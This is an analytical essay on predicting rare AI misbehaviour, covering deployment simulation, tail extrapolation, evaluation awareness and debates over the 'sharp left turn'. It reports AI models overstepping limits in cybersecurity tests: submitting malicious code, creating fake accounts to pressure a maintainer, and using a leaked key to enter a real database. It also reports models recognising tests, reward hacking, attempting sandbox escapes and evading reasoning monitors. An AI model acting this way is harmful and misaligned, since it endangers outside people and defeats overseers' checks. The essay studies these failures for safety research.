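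The comparison also cannot reveal mistakes that the graders make every time. The forecast and the real rate both come from the same graders, so any subtle kind of lie they overlook will be missing from both, much as the pressure sensors at Äspö all shared one wrong equation. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, and future models may reveal less there.

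### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

The automated audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues had set a threshold of about one case in 35,000 replies. At that rate, they would expect about 20 cases in the sample, and fewer than ten would be very unlikely. This reasoning is close to the rule of three, but it allows for the possibility that the audit might miss a behaviour that occurs only a few times.

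It also assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs ten times or more. The only evidence for this is one test on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, in which the audit found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with that model. Calculator hacking was quite common in GPT-5.1, so this result is weak evidence that the audit would detect rarer or subtler behaviours.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder test of a monitor for coding agents. The testers removed one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked whether it still flagged those cases. The monitor gave at least a moderate rating to 95% of the severe cases, but a severe rating to fewer than half. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases rated severe, so they could have missed many examples of a new and serious problem.

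### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder, because besides writing replies the agent may edit files, run programs and send data over the internet, hundreds of times in one task. An unreleased model with access to the real systems could do the damage testers were trying to predict, but without working tools it would not behave as it would in use.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose wrongly 49.5%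 of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

This shows that the imitation convinces another model, but not that it produces the right rate of misbehaviour. There is better evidence from GPT-5.4 replaying its own coding work, where it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use. But the imitation was easier in that case, because the same model will often make the same requests to its tools, and the original responses can be copied. A new model that takes a different approach will need responses that nobody has recorded.

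### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish simulation forecasts with its new models, but it could not properly check the first one. In April 2026, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would break its harassment rules in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the simulation had changed too much since then for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates.

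The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was 8.6 harassment cases per 100,000 replies. The same simulation showed no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in this category, so most of the gap between 56 and 8.6 probably reflects changes in how OpenAI measures harassment rather than in how the models behave. OpenAI had good reasons to improve its simulation, but it could have kept the old graders running for one more release to check the old forecast. It has promised to make such checks a priority for future models.

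OpenAI also predicted several changes, including 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of finished work. It called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories, about two changes could be called significant even if nothing had changed.

The forecast for coding agents was more accurate. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unapproved actions, such as deleting stored data, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model in real use by its own staff. However, some of the replayed work came from staff who were already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was not a pure forecast.

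### Extrapolating from near misses

Deployment simulation counts failures, so it cannot estimate the rate of a behaviour that never occurs in the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn from questions that the model answered safely. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply the next time. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the chance that a question produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". Measuring this probability is like measuring how much of a canister wall has corroded instead of waiting for a leak.

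Most of the risk usually comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n reaches, so that Q(1,000) marks the top 0.1%. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log(−log Q(n)) = A + B log n

They estimate A and B by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in a small test, then extend the line to larger n. Under this formula, if we write Q(n) as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by the same number.

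For example, suppose the top 1% of questions have at least a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and it should fall by the same factor with each further tenfold cut in the share of questions.

| One question in | Size of the exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
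|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A test with 1,000 questions would probably not produce a single harmful answer, but the line predicts that the worst question in a million would succeed about one time in 15. Many weak questions can also add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n questions is

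1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are their elicitation probabilities. If a million questions each have a one-in-a-million chance, the total is 63%, although no single question looks dangerous.

### How good the extrapolation is

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel distribution is the right one and that the ten highest values are extreme enough to follow it. Their theoretical argument is an analogy with how language models improve with more training, but the main support is that the method often works on their data.

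They tested it with 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 different prompts that might get another model to give the answer. They measured the responses of two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. To save computing, they usually measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

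When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were. Some forecasts missed by much more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is usually the worse kind of error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

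In a more realistic test, they sampled many full answers from a model for each prompt. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also tested whether any of 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the small test had made the bad option the likelier choice, the method's forecast of that option's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

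Ten points are few for fitting a line, and small errors in the fit grow as the line extends further. In the invented example, if the lowest chance among the top 0.1% of questions were one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst question in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

The line can also miss a different kind of question. Suppose one question in 50,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions has only a 2% chance of including one, and the model's answers to ordinary questions give no sign of the problem. Among 100,000 questions, the chance of at least one is 86%. Short tests of waste glass have the same weakness, because they may end before zeolites form.

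### Failures rarer than the sample

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that common would occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. That frequency may be acceptable for fabricated facts, but not for help with a biological weapon. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

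They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the oversampling, and they cite Jones and colleagues' work as another possible approach. A developer could combine the two methods by taking real conversations, estimating the elicitation probability of each, and extrapolating from the highest probabilities. This would avoid relying on prompts that a model had invented, though sampling many replies to every conversation would take a lot of computation.

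Even then, the evidence for the extrapolation covers only a limited range, because Jones and colleagues never predicted behaviour over more than about a thousand times as many questions as they tested. To stay within that range, a developer who expected a billion questions would need to test about a million. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend much further, since this would lengthen the line on a logarithmic plot only slightly. But a new kind of question is most likely to appear in that added range.

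### New tools and new tasks

Old conversations contain no requests that depend on a tool people did not yet have. If a new model can make payments or control a computer, for example, replaying last month's chats will hardly test those abilities. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly. A larger sample of old conversations does not help, because none of them include the new situations.

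Two results for the same model show how much its rate of misbehaviour can depend on the tasks it is given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of them (0.06%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether internet use was forbidden, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions forbade internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

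Both results can be correct because the two rates measure different things. Ordinary coding tasks rarely put the model in a situation like the institute's challenges, so a low average rate on those tasks is weak evidence of how it would behave in such a situation. Astra also often considered that the challenges might be simulated, which may have affected what it did. OpenAI treats the coding result as evidence about use by its own staff, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

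### Users who change

People also adapt to a new model. If it is better at medicine or law, they will bring it harder cases. Attackers adapt on purpose, and once someone finds a trick that works, thousands of others can copy it. Jones and colleagues assume in their extrapolation that test questions and real questions come from the same source, and they did not study what happens when this stops being true.

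Williams and colleagues indirectly tested the effect of older conversations by repeating their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, which is better than chance. Forecasts of common chat behaviour therefore seem to stay fairly accurate when the users change moderately. The test did not include attackers who had studied the new model or people who had handed over their work to an agent.

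A developer can reduce the problem by releasing a model to a small group first and making a new forecast from their conversations before expanding access. Similarly, Jones and colleagues suggest that developers of models already in use track the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic and estimate how much longer the model could run before a failure became likely. This would catch a gradual change in what people ask, but could be too late for an attack that works the first time someone tries it.

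## Which early signs in AI systems are diagnostic

Replaying old conversations cannot show harms that are too rare or too new to appear in them, so developers also look for signs that a model is misaligned, meaning it does not reliably act as intended or stay within the limits people have set. These signs are harder to interpret than readings from a repository, because a misaligned model that detects a test may behave well until the test is over.

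### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that her new model is misaligned. A sound model passes each of her tests 99% of the time. A misaligned model passes 95% of the time if it usually recognises tests, and 70% of the time if it does not recognise them. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.96 (95% divided by 99%) for the misaligned model that usually recognises tests and 0.71 for the one that does not.

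| If a misaligned model would | Chance of misalignment after one pass | After twenty independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise tests and pass 95% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Not recognise tests and pass 70% | 7.3% | 0.01% |

To get the chance below 1%, she would need seven passes if misaligned models do not recognise tests, and 59 if they do.

A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Even if misaligned models usually recognise tests, they fail five times as often as sound ones, so a single failure raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 36%.

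The figures for twenty passes assume the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose 95% of misaligned models pass every test and the other 5% fail every one, while 99% of sound models pass them all and 1% fail them all. The pass rates on any single test are the same as before, but the developer now learns no more from twenty passes than from one, and the chance of misalignment stays at 9.6%.

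Real test sets can come close to this, because the same team often writes all the scenarios with the same software and in the same style. A few scenarios with different authors, tasks and styles may provide more evidence than hundreds of variants of one scenario.

### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a whole transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use, a method taken from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by Needham and colleagues. Second, a monitor checked whether the reasoning that the model writes out before answering included statements that someone was testing its alignment. Third, the researchers counted reasoning about how others would check or score the work, which they call metagaming.

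| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. In the researchers' deployment simulation, the rates for all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

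A model that behaved well only when this detector would classify a conversation as a test would behave well in about 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations. The measurements show that GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real conversations, but not that it used this ability to decide when to behave well. An aligned model can recognise a test just as easily, so test awareness on its own is weak evidence of misalignment, and it mainly makes a passed test less informative.

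The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

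### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve secret data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

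In September, Anthropic published its assessment of four other incidents from its cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

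Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misalignment this severe. None had combined an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models for AISI in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its reasoning to see why it held back in other runs. Anthropic ran a similar simulation 150 times and counted any severely harmful action, including creating a fake identity or deceiving a person.

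| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Main reason for holding back (AISI) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | – |
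| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | – |

Mythos 5.1 looks about a hundred times worse in Anthropic's test than in AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and the AI system that ran its scenarios tried to provoke misconduct. Both tests rank Mythos 5 as the worst Claude model by far, but neither gives a rate that applies to real use.

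### Why newer Claude models attacked less

One explanation is that changes to training made later models better. Anthropic suspects this, although it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

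The other explanation for the drop in attacks is that newer models are better at noticing when someone is testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning whether it was being tested in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models raised the possibility of a test much more often. The researchers therefore could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

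Both explanations predict very few attacks in a test that the model recognises, so the drop alone cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them would take a test that models do not recognise. Anthropic's replays of the real incidents come closer to such a test because they use records of what the internet actually returned. Anthropic stopped each record just before a harmful step and let a model choose what to do next. In the record of Mythos 5's own incident, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 85%. In records from two other models, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% and 82% of the time.

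These results suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. But each replay covered only one step, which followed many steps taken by a different model, and Mythos 5.1 might still have recognised the hacking exercise as a test. The result can also depend heavily on the scenario. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 record but almost never in one of the others. A developer who had tested it only on variants of the first scenario would have seen no failures and wrongly concluded that it reliably holds back.

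Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. A model may be more likely to attack if it believes that the target is simulated and that nobody would be hurt, though it seems less likely to attack if it suspects an alignment test. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described the environment as fake. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

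The researchers nevertheless recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when it attacked real people. This seems right, but an attack is weaker evidence if aligned models would also attack targets they correctly believed were fake.

A model's reasons for holding back might be a better guide to later models than its attack rate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked in 7% of runs, and the rate also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. However, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly held back because an attack would be out of scope or harmful, and GPT-6 Astra still attacked far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few pairs of models to compare, the reasons are at best weak evidence of how later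 models will behave.

### Asking the model what it would do

A model's answer about whether an action is acceptable may not predict whether it will take that action. Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two using the July incident. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

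Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Since models that attack also give the correct answer, that answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Safety tests that consist of questions about right and wrong therefore provide little evidence of whether a model will attack.

Anthropic found that the length of the task also matters. It took the record of Mythos 5's incident and inserted a reminder that only certain systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The incident ran to 1,881 actions, so a test that gives an instruction and checks the next step would reveal little about whether the model still follows it hours later.

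### Cheating in training

During training, a model practises tasks and software scores its attempts. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, a behaviour called reward hacking. Developers can find many examples before release, so reward hacking would be a convenient early sign if it predicted worse misconduct.

Anthropic tested Claude models in a simulation based on a real incident in which OpenAI's models had reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. No released model it tested reproduced the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating carried out parts of it. That version differed from the released one in its training, so the result is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to more serious misconduct. It also shows that the simulation can catch at least one bad model, which makes the other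 models' passes more meaningful.

The experiment does not show how well ordinary amounts of cheating predict which model will fail later. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason models try to break out of a sandbox, the closed environment they work in. It tested this in tasks unrelated to hacking, such as software engineering. Mythos 5 attempted to break out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, which fits the hacking results. But Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model, had the highest rate at 70%, although it took severely harmful actions in only 27% of the hacking runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1.

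Across the eight models that Anthropic ran both tests on, the correlation between the two rates is only about 0.2, and it is negative without Mythos 5. Frequent cheating is a good reason to investigate a model, but the absence of cheating on one kind of task is weak evidence about whether the model will cheat on another.

### Audits of models with planted goals

How much a developer should trust a clean audit depends on how often auditors would find a real problem. Researchers can measure this by planting a problem in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal activity or training data, did not.

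If auditors found 75% of hidden goals and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to 2.7%. A clean audit would then be far better evidence than a pass on a test the model recognises as a test. But four teams auditing one model are too small a sample to establish such a rate, and a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. If auditors found only 10% of accidental goals, a clean audit would lower the chance only to 9.1%.

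Unlike a test that looks only for misconduct, an audit can find a goal before the model acts on it, provided the goal already affects the model's answers or internal activity. UK AISI, for example, tested three earlier Claude models for research sabotage and found none, but noted that its method might miss sabotage by a sophisticated model that acts only when it is confident of success.

### Written reasoning

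Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a harmful plan that the model never acts on. An explicit plan to deceive someone is strong evidence of misalignment, because aligned models should rarely write one. Reasoning without such a plan is good evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model's reasoning would usually contain one.

How often a model's reasoning fails to match its actions varies greatly between models. UK AISI examined cases in which a model had already begun to sabotage a task and continued to do so. It found a mismatch in 65% of these cases for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, and in 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why the rates differ.

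Forkast reports an even larger change between two OpenAI models. When testers instructed the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all cases with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose such a monitor raises a false alarm for 1% of aligned models. If it raises no alarm, an initial 10% chance of misalignment falls to about 0.1% when the monitor catches 99% of misaligned models, but only to about 9.1% when it catches 11%. The test measured whether the models could evade the monitor when told to, not whether they would try on their own, but a developer can no longer assume that the old detection rate holds for a new model.

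A model's reasoning can also mislead when the model has no plan to deceive. In the incident with the Python package, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called evidence real in about 1% of its actions. A new Anthropic monitor designed to read reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nobody was at risk.

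Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. A monitor that also checks which systems a model has contacted would depend less on the model's own account.

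### Measurements of internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. In principle, these are the most promising sign for a model that behaves well in every test, because a hidden intention might show up in them before it affects any action.

Anthropic applied two such tools to Mythos 5's incident. One describes in ordinary language what the internal activity seems to represent. In 44 (19%) of 234 actions in which the model referred to its surroundings as simulated, this tool gave signs that they were real, although the model had written nothing to that effect. The other measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored slightly higher than usual in 11.6% of the positions where the model called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

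Anthropic considers these results weak. Treated as a likelihood ratio, the second pair of figures is only about 1.4. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the first tool gives the same sign when the surroundings really are simulated, and Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can be made up. Anthropic also applied this tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless. In 4% of them, the tool repeatedly gave descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Those descriptions could just reflect the text, since the model was arguing that it could continue.

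Anthropic's researchers also knew what the model had done before they looked inside it. An early sign would have to distinguish a misaligned model from sound ones before anything went wrong. Developers could test a measurement on a mix of ordinary models and models with planted goals, if the people reading the results did not know which were which. They would learn how often the measurement misses a misaligned model and how often it wrongly flags a sound one.

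## Whether good behaviour carries over to more capable AI

Tests, audits and monitoring examine a model that already exists. Developers also want to use today's models to predict the behaviour of much more capable ones, including models so powerful that people might not be able to undo their worst failures. Disagreement about this inference is mostly about whether such failures would first appear in a smaller, correctable form.

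### The sharp left turn

The best-known argument against the inference comes from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *A central AI alignment problem*, he expects that at some point a model's abilities will extend to fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour will not. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

His reason is that a model learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different training tasks, so enough training of almost any kind leads towards general ability. Nothing similar moves a model's goals towards those its developers want. A capable reasoner could pursue almost any goal, and most goals give it a reason to resist shutdown.

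Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and the apes evolved hunger and a sex drive, which usually led them to do so. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these desires instead of making reproduction their main goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children. Someone who had observed only the apes would have seen nothing to suggest that their descendants would do this.

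The example has the same strengths and weaknesses as the old copper that corrosion researchers study. It really happened, over a far longer period than any experiment could cover, but it is a single case, and the process differed from AI training in important ways. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust their methods. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a later book that Soares co-wrote, argues that what evolution selected for may have carried over rather well, since most people still want children, and usually their own.

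*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews this debate, including the opposite claim that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

Soares also describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains its models to follow goals stated in English, to let operators remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works until the models become much more capable. He therefore expects scores on alignment tests to keep improving until then and to give people a false sense of security.

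This invites the objection that no evidence could count against Soares's prediction. He replies that he is naming in advance the results that would not reassure him. He might be reassured by a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model, or by seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a turn, but he cannot say beforehand which levels those are. That makes his prediction very hard to test, because he can always say the turn will come at a slightly higher level. The prediction could still be true, just as SKB's clay could wash away in the meltwater of a future ice age, although nobody can observe that today.

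### Failures that need an opportunity

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) put more weight on opportunity in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the period before AI could kill everyone if it tried and the period after. People can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

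Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses the name "King Lear problem" for the question of whether an AI's good behaviour will carry over as it becomes more capable. Shakespeare's Lear had to decide how much power to give each daughter while he still held all of it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers it fundamental that developers need a model to reject harmful options even when they cannot safely test whether it will.

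A model that would seize power only if it expected to succeed behaves exactly like an aligned model until it has that expectation. Good behaviour before then is equally likely from either model, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which one is being observed. This argument applies even if AI improves gradually, provided there is a point after which failures can no longer be corrected.

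### Whether a bad model would give itself away

The most direct reply is that some misaligned models would act too early. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, written by an alignment researcher, objects to the book's sharp line between the time before AI is capable enough to succeed and the time after. So far, abilities have grown continuously, and different skills have passed the human level at different times. If a tendency to act covertly also grows from one generation to the next, some models will act on it before they are capable enough to succeed. We should then see many smaller accidents first, and people with AI tools would be better able to deal with them.

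How much this helps depends on how often a misaligned model shows signs of misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer's training methods produce models that would seize power when they could. Ten generations of models then show no sign of this.

| Chance that each misaligned generation gives itself away | Chance that the methods are bad after ten clean generations |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% |
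| 20% for the first three generations, then zero | 5.4% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| Zero | 10% |

The second row follows a scenario that a commenter proposed below the post. In it, models above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the models that scheme badly, and these may differ from competent schemers in the respects that matter. The post's author thinks models are unlikely to wait that patiently, because a model would have to care only about a takeover and be content for a later model to carry it out.

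The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 fit the prediction that failures appear early, since models attacked real organisations long before they could have threatened everyone. But those models were recklessly pursuing a task that people had given them, and anyone who read the logs could see what they were doing. The incidents are much weaker evidence of whether a model with a hidden aim of its own would reveal it.

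Lawfare's review considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Evidence from present models is relevant mainly to the first and third.

### Trust built in small steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that people need to align only an AI about as capable as they are. That AI then aligns a slightly more capable one, and so on, so nobody has to align a system vastly more capable than themselves. As the models become harder to check, the labour available to check them also grows.

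In the post's example, developers first train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, where the developers can still check the results. They then ask these agents to build a system trustworthy enough for 24-month tasks. Many 12-month agents could grade one 24-month agent. They could also test it on past events whose outcomes they know but have withheld from it, so that even a weaker grader could check its answers.

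Engineers have long built trust in machines by changing little from one generation to the next. Littlewood and Strigini describe how designers of conventional machines usually replace a part that has proved weak, test the new part, and use a simple model of the machine to show that improving the part improves the whole. If each version runs long enough to build a convincing record, a series of such changes could in principle make an ordinarily reliable product extremely reliable.

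But the argument does not always hold, even for simple structures. Reinforcing one part of a frame may shift the strain to another part not designed to bear it. In some large programs, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that designers must at least keep the interactions between parts simple and well understood. They also recommend safety monitors that are as independent as possible of the main system.

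AI development meets these conditions poorly. Training can change parameters throughout a model, so there is seldom a single new part to test separately. Nobody has a simple account of how the parameters interact. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for GPT-5.6 in July, so GPT-5.5 had about three months of use before the next version. That is plenty of time to measure common failures in chats, but not to build up a record in rare situations. If one generation of AI checks the next, the checker may not be independent, because similar training may have given both the same flaws.

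The number of steps matters too. By the formula that gives a method a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of working next time after n successes in n attempts, the chance that it also works for the next m generations in a row is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After ten good generations, the chance that the next ten will all be good is 11/21, or 52%. This is nearly the same as the result for the repository with 50 clean years, because in both cases the observer knows only the record.

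Not every generation has to be good, however, if people notice the bad ones and correct them in time. Suppose each new generation has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and developers catch and fix 95% of the dangerous ones. The chance that at least one gets through in ten generations is then about 5%. If they catch only half, it rises to about 40%. Stepwise trust therefore depends at least as much on whether detection keeps up as on the size of the steps. One reasoning monitor's detection rate collapsed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which is a bad sign, although developers do not rely on a single monitor.

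Commenters on the post also questioned whether anyone could tell if a successor was better aligned. One recalled an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand, and the hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball. A plan for aligning the next model could mislead its graders in the same way. The post replies that a slightly weaker AI would do the checking, but the same problem arises with the first AI that people trust to check. The post concedes that the first such systems might scheme by default, and argues only that nobody should be confident that they will.

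### What more training did to o3

Researchers can study part of this question on existing models by comparing stages of a single training run. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at tasks. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, observing the model's behaviour doesn't show which of the two it has learned.

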